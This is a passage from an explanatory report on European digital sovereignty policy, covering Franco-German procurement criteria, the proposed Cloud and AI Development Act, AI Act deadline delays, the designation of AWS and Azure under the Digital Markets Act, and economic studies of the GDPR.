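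D'Agrain's main example was VMware, whose software lets one machine do the work of several. Every Cigref member used the software in some form when the American chip company Broadcom announced in 2022 that it would buy VMware. Cigref had already complained to the French competition authority about Broadcom's conduct after earlier takeovers. D'Agrain said that Broadcom raised prices sharply and made one-sided changes to the licences in 2024 and 2025. Broadcom could do this because its customers would have needed years to leave, and a European owner in the same position could have done it too.

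The Cloudflare outage on the day of the summit was a technical failure, not the result of pressure. According to the company, a database change doubled the size of a file that helps it recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed on machines across the network. Websites around the world became unreachable at about 12:20 Berlin time, and most traffic was flowing again by 15:30, shortly before Merz spoke.

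Macron used the failure to argue for common European security mechanisms, which is reasonable, but the failure is weak evidence for buying European. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre run by the French company OVHcloud, and some customers permanently lost their data. Customers can protect themselves from an outage by using a second supplier or keeping a backup elsewhere.

### What a European supplier would change

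| Risk | Who can cause it | Would a European supplier remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cut-off | The US government, through sanctions or export controls | Largely, if the supplier can run without American updates and is willing to keep serving people under US sanctions |
| Access to data | US courts and intelligence services | Largely, if the supplier has no American parent and little business in the United States; European authorities could still demand data, and spies could still break in |
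| Price increases | The supplier | No, though another good competitor would help |
| Outages | Technical faults, fires, attacks | No |

The first two rows support Macron's preference for European suppliers, but only those that meet the conditions. Many of the companies on stage in Berlin don't. For example, SAP sells widely in the United States, and Delos runs Microsoft's software. The last two rows support the people who want easier switching, whoever the supplier is.

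D'Agrain says that most large organisations in Cigref now keep their most sensitive data on their own machines and knowingly use American services for the rest. For a moderate price, this protects the sensitive data from American access. But the organisations are still exposed to a cut-off, because they can't work if their email, accounts and AI tools stop.

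## Which suppliers count as European, and whether the state should prefer them

In Berlin, France and Germany asked their task force to draft the written criteria that purchasing officers need to compare how independent bidders are. Wildberger and Le Hénanff presented the criteria on 17 June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) links the launch to the American order against Anthropic's best models five days earlier.

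The task force was meant to define a European digital service, but its members defined digital sovereignty instead. Their joint paper lists about thirty criteria, and the one closest to a test of nationality is that the supplier's ultimate parent company should have its head office in an EU member state.

That rule is fairly clear, though it can give odd results. A company with its head office in Paris counts as European even if American funds own most of its shares, because the two governments ask only for transparency about ownership. A Berlin start-up that has moved its parent company to Delaware to please American investors does not count, even if all its staff work in Berlin.

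### The joint paper

In the text BMDS published with its press release, France and Germany define digital sovereignty as "the capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies". They include hardware and say that all of this should be done independently and securely. The purpose is to give the EU, a state, a public office or a company the final say over its own processes.

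France and Germany's definition of digital sovereignty now starts with the ability to make technology, whereas the member states started with the ability to regulate it in the Berlin declaration. This part of the definition is closer to Macron's position than to Wildberger's. A ministry that can choose between two good American products has the real choice Wildberger often speaks of, even though nobody in Europe has developed or provided either product. Merz would recognise his own view in the next part, where the two governments want requirements to match the risk in each case and favour solutions that are competitive in technology and cost.

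They break the definition down into six dimensions.

| Dimension | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Ability to set and enforce conditions | Head office of the top holding company in the EU or, under conditions, in a trusted partner state; compliance with EU law; disclosure of ownership shares and of dependence on non-EU countries; legal and technical limits on foreign access to critical data |
| Ability to design and use technology | Leading research; finance for growing start-ups; users who can help develop a product, especially through open source; enough skilled staff to buy and run digital systems |
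| Economic value creation | Share of value added in the EU; location of employees, research and operational control; use of European suppliers |
| Protection of data | Highest standards for the most sensitive data; safeguards against foreign laws that reach into Europe; mandatory privacy technology |
| Substitutability and interoperability | Modular design; open standards and interfaces; a full list of software components; a plan for leaving the supplier; more than one supplier |
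| Resilient infrastructure | Critical systems under domestic control; enough data centres; varied supply chains; secure and sustainable energy; networks and access to satellites |

An official can check some of this in a bid. The company register shows where the parent company is, and the contract shows whether there is an exit plan. But the official can't score a hosting company on Europe's energy prices or satellites, which are the responsibility of governments. The joint paper mixes a checklist for buyers with a programme for industrial policy. It leaves the hardest question about data to the Commission, asking it to define the highest standards, and so repeats a call for such standards made in Berlin seven months earlier.

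The requirements for each dimension depend on risk. A system whose failure or exposure would do serious harm needs more sovereignty than a harmless one, and buyers may set different requirements for the components of a single product. In addition, "strengths in one dimension can – depending on the context – compensate deficits in others".

This approach lets a supplier's strengths on some criteria make up for a failure on another. That is sensible for a town library, which can accept a foreign owner if the software is cheap, secure and easy to replace. It is risky for a hospital, because if a foreign government can switch off the patient records, spare data centres run by the same provider don't help. The words "depending on the context" let an official refuse such a trade-off, but the two governments don't name any context in which the official must refuse it.

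### Limits and trusted partners

France and Germany address the joint paper mainly to the Commission and the other member states, and it binds none of them. It leaves out defence and national security, which the EU treaties reserve to each state. Private companies can use the criteria to examine their own dependence, but the governments impose no conditions on what companies buy. The paper also provides no new money, as CNLL complained. A ministry that applies the criteria has to find the funds through its existing budget procedure and show that the extra cost is proportionate.

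The two governments also want buyers to enforce their conditions only as far as the EU's trade commitments allow. An American bidder that loses points because its head office is in the United States might have grounds to complain under the World Trade Organization agreement on public contracts.

Suppliers from outside the EU can qualify if they come from "trusted international partners". These are countries that respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law, have basic standards of data protection, and meet Europe's requirements for digital sovereignty. The last condition is a little circular, since the category of trusted partners was meant to define when a foreign supplier meets those requirements. France and Germany name no country and give no procedure for choosing one, so governments can disagree about whether the United States qualifies, as they can under the Berlin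 declaration.

### Three bids for a city's cloud

Suppose a city wants to rent cloud services for the patient records of its hospital and for its events calendar. It receives three bids:

- A European-owned cloud runs mostly open-source software of its own choosing in a handful of data centres.
- A European company runs Microsoft's technology under licence, as Bleu and Delos do.
- The European subsidiary of an American hyperscaler offers local staff, open interfaces and a large network of data centres.

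The joint paper has no points system, so the city's purchasing officer invents one and scores each bid from 0 to 10 on each dimension.

| Dimension | European-owned cloud | European company with Microsoft technology | Subsidiary of a US hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Design and use | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Value creation | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Data protection | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Substitutability | 5 | 2 | 7 |
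| Infrastructure | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Another officer might give somewhat different marks, but these are easy to defend. The European-owned cloud scores well on enforcement because it has no parent outside the EU, and badly on infrastructure because it has few sites. The licensed Microsoft cloud also has European owners, but it gets only 2 for substitutability because the hospital would build its work around Microsoft's products, which the operator couldn't replace either. The subsidiary gets 2 for enforcement because an American court can give orders to its parent, and 8 for infrastructure because it has many data centres and large security teams.

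The officer then has to decide how much each dimension counts.

| Weights | European-owned cloud | European company with Microsoft technology | Subsidiary of a US hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Patient records: enforcement and data protection 30% each, the rest 10% each | 7.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Events calendar: substitutability and infrastructure 30% each, the rest 10% each | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

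The European-owned cloud wins the patient records contract comfortably, and the American subsidiary narrowly wins the calendar contract. This is roughly how a risk-based approach should work. But the European-owned cloud would win the calendar contract too if the officer gave substitutability and infrastructure 28 percent each instead of 30, and the joint paper gives no reason to prefer 30.

Minimum marks would change the outcome even more. If the city required at least 5 for enforcement, it would exclude the American subsidiary from both competitions, and a minimum of 3 for substitutability would exclude the European company with Microsoft technology. France and Germany set no minimum, so officials in Lyon and Leipzig could both apply the joint paper faithfully to these three bids and buy from different companies. This flexibility may be why two governments that disagreed about European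 preference could agree on the text.

Procurement law gives some protection against favouritism, because the city has to announce its criteria before the bids arrive and can't change them afterwards. But the city usually has a good idea of who will bid, so it could still choose criteria that suit a favourite.

Some of these choices may fall to the Franco-German Forum for the Future, which the two ministers relaunched on the same day. The forum is based on Article 22 of the 2019 Aachen Treaty, and in August 2025 the governments decided to turn it towards digital policy. According to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), it brings together companies, researchers and officials, and its first two tasks are to compile a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public buyers and to develop a method for measuring what digital dependence costs businesses. The catalogue's compilers will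 have to decide whether to include Delos, and many officials will probably find it easier to consult a list than to weigh six dimensions themselves.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package

Wildberger wanted the Franco-German definition to go into EU law, but the Commission had presented its own draft two weeks earlier, on 3 June 2026. The Tech Sovereignty Package contains two proposed laws, a revised Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open source and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums attached to it, including 120 billion euros more for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036 and 100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing sites. Most of these are sums the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of the money coming from private investors. Open source would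 get 2 billion euros over seven years.

The Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of protection for public purchasing. The top two generally exclude providers under foreign control. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists further conditions, including infrastructure in the EU for level 1, European staff for level 3 and control over the whole supply chain for level 4.

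The procedure, as set out in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), would go like this:

1. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state works out which public activities help to preserve public order and whether each of them needs level 2, 3 or 4. If the Commission finds a choice inappropriate, it can set the level itself.
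2. A cloud provider applies for recognition in the country of its European head office. For level 1 it assesses itself. For the higher levels it pays for an independent audit, which it has to renew every year.
3. The national authority has 60 days to examine the application, and the other member states then have another 60 to object. The Commission settles any dispute that remains.
4. Public offices buy only services with the required level. For activities that don't affect public order, level 1 is enough.
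5. An office whose present service falls short has to move to another one within 12 months at most.

An office can avoid these duties if no recognised service meets its needs, if it received no suitable bid in a similar tender during the previous year, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The Commission doesn't propose a figure for disproportionate cost, so a hospital that wants to keep Microsoft has a lot of room to argue that switching would be too expensive. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the purchasing rules don't cover city-owned utilities, so they could also carry on as before.

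The levels determine who may bid. A separate rule on "Union added value" is closer to what Macron meant by preference. It would require public offices buying innovative cloud services or AI to give bidders some credit for contributing to the European industry, such as by using software or chips designed in the EU. Suppose a city awards up to 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for added value, and calculates price points by dividing the lowest price by the bidder's price and multiplying by 50. If an American company makes the cheapest offer and gets 2 points for added value, a European rival with the same quality score and 9 points for added value can charge about 16 percent more and still tie.

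The Commission doesn't set the number of points, but it requires such criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive". This is hard to apply, because any criterion that carries points will sometimes decide a close contest. The losing bidder can then argue in court that it was decisive. Cautious cities will therefore give such criteria very few points.

Member states would also aim to give at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms. OVHcloud and Schwarz Digits are far too big to qualify, so they would not benefit directly. The Commission could buy cloud services on behalf of national authorities, and public bodies could share their own data centres through a new network. The article on open source obliges governments only to encourage its use, although the heading includes the words "open source first".

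### How the Act differs from the joint paper

| Question | Joint paper | Proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| What do the criteria cover? | All digital technology, including hardware | Cloud services for public bodies; the levels leave out hardware |
| Can a strength make up for a weakness? | Yes, depending on the context | No; a provider has to meet every criterion of its level and of the levels below |
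| Who decides how much protection a purchase needs? | The buyer | The member state, unless the Commission overrules it |
| What about defence? | Left out | Included, with the highest level for the most critical activities |
| When can foreign-controlled providers qualify as equals? | If they come from a trusted partner; no procedure | At level 3, if the Commission recognises their home country |
| What about private companies? | Voluntary use | Voluntary at first; the Commission could later bind some essential companies |

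Under the Act, the city's weights would no longer determine who can compete for the patient records. If Germany put hospital records at level 3, the American subsidiary would be excluded, however good its data centres are. The European company with Microsoft technology has the right owners and staff, but auditors would still have to decide whether Microsoft's control over the code and updates leaves it independent enough. At level 2, all three bidders might qualify. Zuzanna Warso and Irion conclude that this level still allows sovereign clouds that involve American hyperscalers. The events calendar would need only level 1, where all three could compete and the cheapest bid would often win.

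The Commission's method is better for the hospital, because losing service does the same damage however well the provider scores on other criteria. But it is also cruder, since a provider that narrowly misses one criterion is in the same position as one that misses ten. A small European company may also lose a contract because it can't afford the audit.

Warso and Irion have a different concern, that the levels will limit what public buyers can ask for. Most activities would be at level 1. Because these don't affect public order, states would never examine them for foreign access or disruption. Warso and Irion want public bodies to be free to choose a higher level for these activities too. They also object to leaving out hardware, since software and chips depend on each other. That criticism is right in principle, but a strict hardware rule would exclude almost every provider in Europe today,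 because nearly all use American processors.

The two texts also treat foreign partners differently. France and Germany ask whether a country shares European values, while the Commission requires it to meet six conditions. Besides meeting the conditions on data and sanctions, the country has to keep its own cloud market open to European companies and give them equal access to public contracts, so the rule is partly a trade offer. Warso and Irion point out that the Commission could recognise more countries after the Act is in force, and they want a public consultation each time. Their concern is reasonable because recognition would be a convenient concession in a trade dispute, although American sanctions law should prevent recognition of the United States.

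### How the industry reacted

France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 as an association that sets common rules for cloud services and data exchange, and its members have included American hyperscalers. Gaia-X praises the joint paper for going beyond broad political language and agrees that sovereignty is "not only about ownership". It recommends its own trust framework for putting the criteria into practice. Gaia-X was likely to welcome the paper, which includes the open standards and easy switching it has promoted for years. It doesn't address how to weight the criteria, although any practical framework would need weights.

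On the day of publication, eco (2026) called the criteria fundamentally sound but rejected "blanket rules on country of origin". It thinks buyers should look at security, data protection, transparency and whether customers can switch providers. This position conflicts with the head-office criterion, and eco could welcome the joint paper only because a bidder that fails that criterion can make up for it elsewhere. For the same reason, eco would probably find the Commission's upper levels much harder to accept. It also asked the two governments to align their criteria with the Act, since providers would otherwise have to pay to meet both national and European tests.

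European cloud sellers want more from the Act. Connect Europe (2026) represents the large telecoms operators, many of which sell cloud services. It welcomes the common criteria and asks for demand-side measures that "create real market opportunities for European providers". Its main complaint is about the zones in which data centres would get permits within a year. It argues that only companies that can raise a lot of money quickly will be able to fill these zones, so the zones could strengthen the providers that already dominate. Connect Europe wants the same fast permits everywhere, including for old telephone exchanges that operators convert into small data centres. Its members own many of these exchanges and would benefit, but its worry about the dominant providers is reasonable, since capacity that Amazon builds does not make Europe more independent.

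### The negotiations in late 2026

The European Parliament presented its draft report on the Act on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The draft goes further than the Commission by extending compulsory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services. That would be a big step towards the regulatory preference that Lescure wanted.

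Connect Europe urged caution, as Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports. Its members sell cloud services to the state, but they also run critical networks and describe themselves as some of the heaviest users of cloud and AI. They gain customers if ministries must prefer European suppliers, but they could have to replace some of their own suppliers if the preference also binds telecoms companies. Industry support for the Act therefore does not necessarily mean support for European preference in general.

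The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as unfinished on 18 November. Several European organisations supported the Act, while most of those who called it discriminatory came from outside the EU. By early December Parliament had a draft but no final position for talks with the member states. On 3 December national ministers debated a separate act on the general rules for public procurement, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Governments that want a broader European preference could pursue it through the procurement act, since the Cloud and AI Development Act covers only part of what public offices buy.

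### What evidence would show that preference works

A state can prefer European suppliers to protect its sensitive systems or to help those suppliers grow, and success looks different in each case.

Protection is the easier of the two to test. A government could have the hospital's provider run a copy of the system for 90 days without any update, licence check or technical help from the United States, and see whether doctors can still open the records. If the provider passes, and the price is close to what the Commission expects, the preference has worked, even if no European company gains a private customer. If Delos or Bleu failed such a test, their European ownership would matter much less than a table of marks suggests.

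European providers' share of the cloud market would be a misleading measure of growth, because it rises automatically if the law makes ministries buy European services. Sales to private companies and to customers outside Europe are more informative, because those buyers can choose freely. A provider that still earns most of its revenue from ministries after ten years is relying on a protected market, as Merz feared, rather than using government contracts to win other customers.

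Researchers could also compare companies that narrowly won a public contract with companies that narrowly lost one. If the winners' private sales were up by 30 percent three years later and the losers' by 10 percent, the contract would probably explain most of the gap, because the two groups were nearly alike at the start. Economists who did this for public auctions in Brazil found that the winners went on growing after their contracts had ended. This supports the idea of the state as an anchor customer, but it isn't evidence for restricting who can bid, because a contract awarded in open competition would have helped its winner too.

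Prices would do more to settle the dispute with the free traders, who expect protected suppliers to become more expensive. Supporters of preference expect those suppliers to catch up. If European providers charge 20 percent more than American ones in the first round of contracts and 10 percent more in the second, with more companies bidding, the supporters are right. If the gap widens, or most offices cite disproportionate cost to avoid the preference, the policy is failing. The Commission would need better records to find out, because the draft requires member states to report how many contracts go to small firms but not the price difference between sovereign and ordinary services.

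If the negotiators finish at the end of 2027 and the Act enters into force early in 2028, its rules will apply from early 2029, and the first offices may need until 2030 to move. The Commission's first evaluation would be due in early 2032, before most of those contracts come up for renewal.

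## Whether looser rules or stricter enforcement helps European firms

New purchasing rules for cloud services won't apply before 2029, but the EU can change or enforce its existing rules sooner. In Berlin, the French and German governments asked for both. They wanted lighter duties under the AI Act and the GDPR, which apply to companies of every size, and a tougher Digital Markets Act (DMA), which binds only the largest platforms. The requests are compatible, but the first rests on the claim that EU rules hold European companies back, and the second on the claim that European companies would grow if the dominant platforms had less power over their customers. Macron's call to innovate before regulating concerns only the first claim.

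### What became law in July 2026

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months, four more than France and Germany had asked for. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the rules could have applied sooner if the Commission judged that standards or official guidance were good enough. After that decision, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and a year for AI built into products.

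Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they also separated the AI proposal from the rest of the package because most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. The new law entered into force on 27 July.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
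| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
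| General-purpose AI models | From 2 August 2025 | No delay |
| GDPR, cookies, cybersecurity and data sharing | Existing law | Changes still under negotiation in summer 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a narrower reason for the delay than the speeches in Berlin suggested. Its recitals state that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a good reason to wait, since a software maker can't follow an unfinished standard, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves harm innovation.

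For some products the delay could become permanent. If a company sells a high-risk system before the new start date, the rules will cover that system only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

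The legislators also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime. The Commission will instead add AI safety requirements to the EU's separate machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Germany is one of the world's leading machine exporters, so this change probably helps European companies in particular more than the general delay does. Companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, which also helps many German manufacturers.

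### High-risk systems and language models

Heise online confused two parts of the AI Act when it tied the delay to large language models. The high-risk rules cover particular uses and the safety components of regulated products. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including large language models, and has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

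Suppose a Berlin company builds a program that runs on a Mistral model and ranks job applicants. The program is high-risk, so the company has until December 2027 to meet the requirements. Mistral still has to document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. It would get the extra time only for a high-risk application it sold itself. The delay therefore gives little direct relief to the European model developers whom Merz and Macron celebrated in Berlin.

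### The unfinished changes to data protection

In the other half of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR. It wanted to confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest and respect certain safeguards. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authorities, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk.

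The most disputed change is to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with numbers, keeps the list that links the two, and passes the records to a software company. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients. The company could then analyse them without following the GDPR. Medical start-ups would gain, but noyb, an Austrian privacy group, objects that advertising companies could use the same argument, since they also track people by numbers instead of names.

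Parliament and the member states were still negotiating these changes in summer 2026, along with changes to the laws on cookies, cybersecurity and data sharing. On 17 July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) called for "more ambition" in the talks while keeping the relevant standards, and set up a high-level working group to help conclude the talks. The governments didn't say which duties they wanted to cut. Companies can't plan around the changes until the negotiators agree on a text.

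### What the delay is worth, and to whom

Delaying the high-risk requirements helps a start-up far less than abolishing them would, because it will still have to pay for compliance eventually. White & Case advises its clients that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". If compliance costs a start-up 300,000 euros, a tenth of its yearly revenue, paying 16 months later saves it about 20,000 euros at an interest rate of 5 percent. It saves more if the missing standards arrive in the meantime, since it then doesn't have to do the work twice. A company that prepared early gains nothing from the delay and loses its head start over competitors that did not.

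American companies get the same extra time. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the AI Act applies worldwide to companies that place AI systems on the EU market. Workday, an American company, sells personnel software that can help employers screen applicants, so the delay benefits both Workday and any European start-up that wants to replace it. If both had to meet the requirements, the start-up might win customers by being the more trustworthy supplier, but the delay postpones that opportunity.

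Legislators can limit relief to companies of a certain size, as they did with the simpler paperwork, or to certain industries, as they did with machinery. Relief for every company lowers costs in Europe but does not necessarily help European suppliers compete with American ones. Businesses that only use AI may still welcome it, since lower compliance costs can make products cheaper whatever the supplier's nationality.

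### Why cloud services had escaped the DMA

Unlike the AI Act, the DMA applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A designation covers a particular service, such as an app store. Six months after designation, the company has to follow a fixed list of duties and bans for that service. It may not, for example, use its business customers' unpublished data to compete with them, or attach disproportionate conditions to ending a contract. The Commission doesn't have to prove first that the company abused its market power, which can take years in an ordinary competition case.

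The Commission normally designates companies as gatekeepers when they meet numerical thresholds. HackerNoon's *European Commission Investigates Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Under DMA* gives two of these, a market value above 75 billion euros and more than 45 million monthly users. The service must also have at least 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Amazon and Microsoft met the threshold for company size and were already gatekeepers for other services, but their cloud services did not meet the user thresholds.

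The DMA's list of services had included cloud computing from the beginning, but the user threshold suits shops and social networks, where each visitor deals with the platform directly. Millions of people can depend on a cloud service without counting as its users. For example, a bank's app may run on Amazon's servers, but someone who checks a balance on it is a customer of the bank, not of Amazon's cloud.

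The Commission can still designate such a service after a market investigation. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists the factors officials consider, including the provider's size, the advantages of scale, the cost of switching and the company's other businesses. Two of the three investigations that Virkkunen announced in Berlin were of this kind, into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. The Dutch competition authority worked on them with the Commission.

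Amazon argued that designation would risk stifling invention and raising costs for European companies. Microsoft said it was ready to contribute to the inquiry. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* supported designation, accusing both companies of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. The institute's support was predictable because it campaigns against monopolies, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion about lock-in.

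### Amazon and Microsoft become cloud gatekeepers

The Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after its 12-month target. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* finds that the two companies have led the market for nearly two decades. Customers find it hard to leave because they build their systems around technical features that only AWS or Azure offers. The companies' heavy investment in AI strengthens their position, since customers increasingly want cloud and AI services together.

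Microsoft and Amazon have until early June 2027 to comply, and they can challenge the decisions in court. Kitson (2026), in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*, writes that the DMA makes it easier to transfer data, change providers or use several at once. Using several at once is the least certain of these, because the law's existing rules on making services work together don't yet apply to cloud computing. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission was checking whether to extend them (The News International, *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA*, 2026).

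This gap matters to a company that wants to move one part of its business to a European provider and leave the rest on Azure. If the two clouds don't work together, the company has to build the connection itself or move everything. A right to move its data helps, but a program written for Azure's own database will still need rewriting.

The Commission's third investigation deals with such problems. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* names poor interoperability between clouds, restricted access to data, product bundling and one-sided contracts. The Commission held expert discussions on technical, financial and contractual conditions on 1 July, but by December it had not decided whether cloud services need additional duties. It had planned to take about 18 months, which would mean a report around May 2027, shortly before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply with the existing duties.

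France and Germany had also asked the Commission to look at AI under the DMA. Ribera called AI and cloud services priorities and announced that "more investigations are on the way", but did not name any companies.

Another EU law, the Data Act, already requires most cloud providers to make switching easier, and from 12 January 2027 it bans them from charging customers for leaving. The law applies to OVHcloud as well as Amazon. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to relax some switching duties for small providers and custom-made services under older contracts. A European provider might welcome less paperwork for its own contracts but still want strict rules for Azure's.

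### Whether enforcement creates European winners

An Azure customer who becomes free to leave may go to Google, the third-largest provider. The Commission did not investigate Google's cloud service for designation. Google complained to the Commission about Microsoft's licence terms in 2024 and withdrew the complaint soon after the cloud investigations began. Stricter enforcement could therefore lower prices and give customers more choice while leaving most of the market with American companies.

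In internet search, a right to choose seems to matter more when users have a good alternative. After a Commission decision against Google in 2018, people setting up a new Android phone in Europe eventually got a screen for choosing a search engine. Russia and Turkey also intervened against Google's default position. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo, found that Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia. Russia had Yandex, a strong search engine that many people already knew. The remedies also differed in design, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to Yandex.

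The evidence from browsers is more encouraging. In March 2024, the DMA forced Apple and Google to offer phone users a choice of browser. Aloha, a small browser company in Cyprus, told Reuters that its EU user numbers rose by 250 percent that month. The figure is weak evidence because Aloha reported it about itself, and a small company can grow that fast by gaining few users. But the timing is consistent with the choice requirement having helped, and makers of independent American browsers also reported gains.

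Cloud customers face a harder decision than phone users because changing a hospital's computer systems, for example, can take years. The first useful evidence will probably come from new projects, which don't require moving existing systems. If European providers win more of these projects after June 2027 without a purchasing preference, that would support the case for enforcement. A fall in Amazon's prices would show that customers gained, but it could also make it harder for European rivals to compete.

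### What studies of the GDPR can show

No study can yet measure how the high-risk rules affect companies, because the rules do not yet apply. There is more evidence on the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Economists have mostly compared companies in the EU with similar ones elsewhere before and after that date. For example, if European investment fell by 10 percent while American investment rose by 5 percent, they would attribute the gap of about 15 percentage points to the law. This is valid only if investment in both places would have followed the same trend without the law.

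In an early version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, from 2018, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used this method to estimate that European technology companies made 17.6 percent fewer investment deals a week than they would have without the law, and raised 39.6 percent less money in an average deal. These estimates cover only the first months, when investors didn't know how strictly authorities would apply the law. An American tax cut at the start of 2018 may also have widened the gap. European venture investment reached a record in 2021 with the GDPR still in force, so any damage did not stop the market from growing.

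The effect on apps may have been greater. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of them left and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the drop in new ones is more worrying, since nobody can know at launch which app will succeed. The study is good evidence that the law reduced the supply of apps. But the GDPR also covers American developers with European users, so the study is much weaker evidence that the law put European developers at a disadvantage.

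Using data from a large cloud provider, Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American ones because of the GDPR. They calculate that the law had the same effect on companies as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Part of the fall in storage is what the legislators wanted, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need. The study can't measure how much privacy people gained.

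*Privacy and Market Concentration* provides the best support for the claim that regulation favours Google. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though an effect remained in advertising. A new law that treats all suppliers alike can therefore still hurt small ones if it makes websites nervous.

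All four studies measure what happened when the EU introduced rules, and removing rules eight years later may not have the opposite effect. Companies have already paid lawyers, rebuilt databases and trained staff, and they won't get that money back. Start-ups founded in 2027 could avoid some of these costs. Changing the rules again also costs money, because every company has to find out which requirements no longer apply.

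### What companies say

Regulation looks like a serious obstacle in company surveys. In a 2024 European Investment Bank survey, about two-thirds of EU companies said business regulation hindered investment, though more cited uncertainty and a shortage of skilled staff. In a 2025 Bitkom survey, roughly half of German companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI, and about as many named a lack of technical knowledge.

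Managers know their own costs better than an economist does, so their survey answers deserve attention. But they lose nothing by complaining about regulation, and may hope that politicians will listen. Surveys also leave out companies that never started because of the rules, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. They can show which obstacles companies notice, but not how much more a company would invest if one of them disappeared. Managers who cite "regulation" may also be thinking of rules such as German building permits, which changing the GDPR would not speed up.

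Complaints about legal uncertainty support clear and stable law more than lighter law. By that standard, setting fixed dates for the high-risk AI rules improved on the Commission's flexible start date. A long argument over the meaning of personal data adds to the uncertainty while it lasts.

### Capital, borders and customers

The GDPR and the AI Act may make it harder for Europe to catch up with foreign technology giants, but they can't explain how the gap began. Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006, 12 years before the GDPR applied and 18 before the AI Act entered into force. Europe already had data-protection law in 2006, but it was less demanding and authorities had weaker powers to punish companies.

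Lack of capital more plausibly explains at least part of it. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, writes that funds in the EU raise 5 percent of the world's venture capital, against 52 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. These figures don't prove that lack of capital is the cause, since investors also avoid places where they expect companies to grow slowly, and strict rules could be one reason for that expectation.

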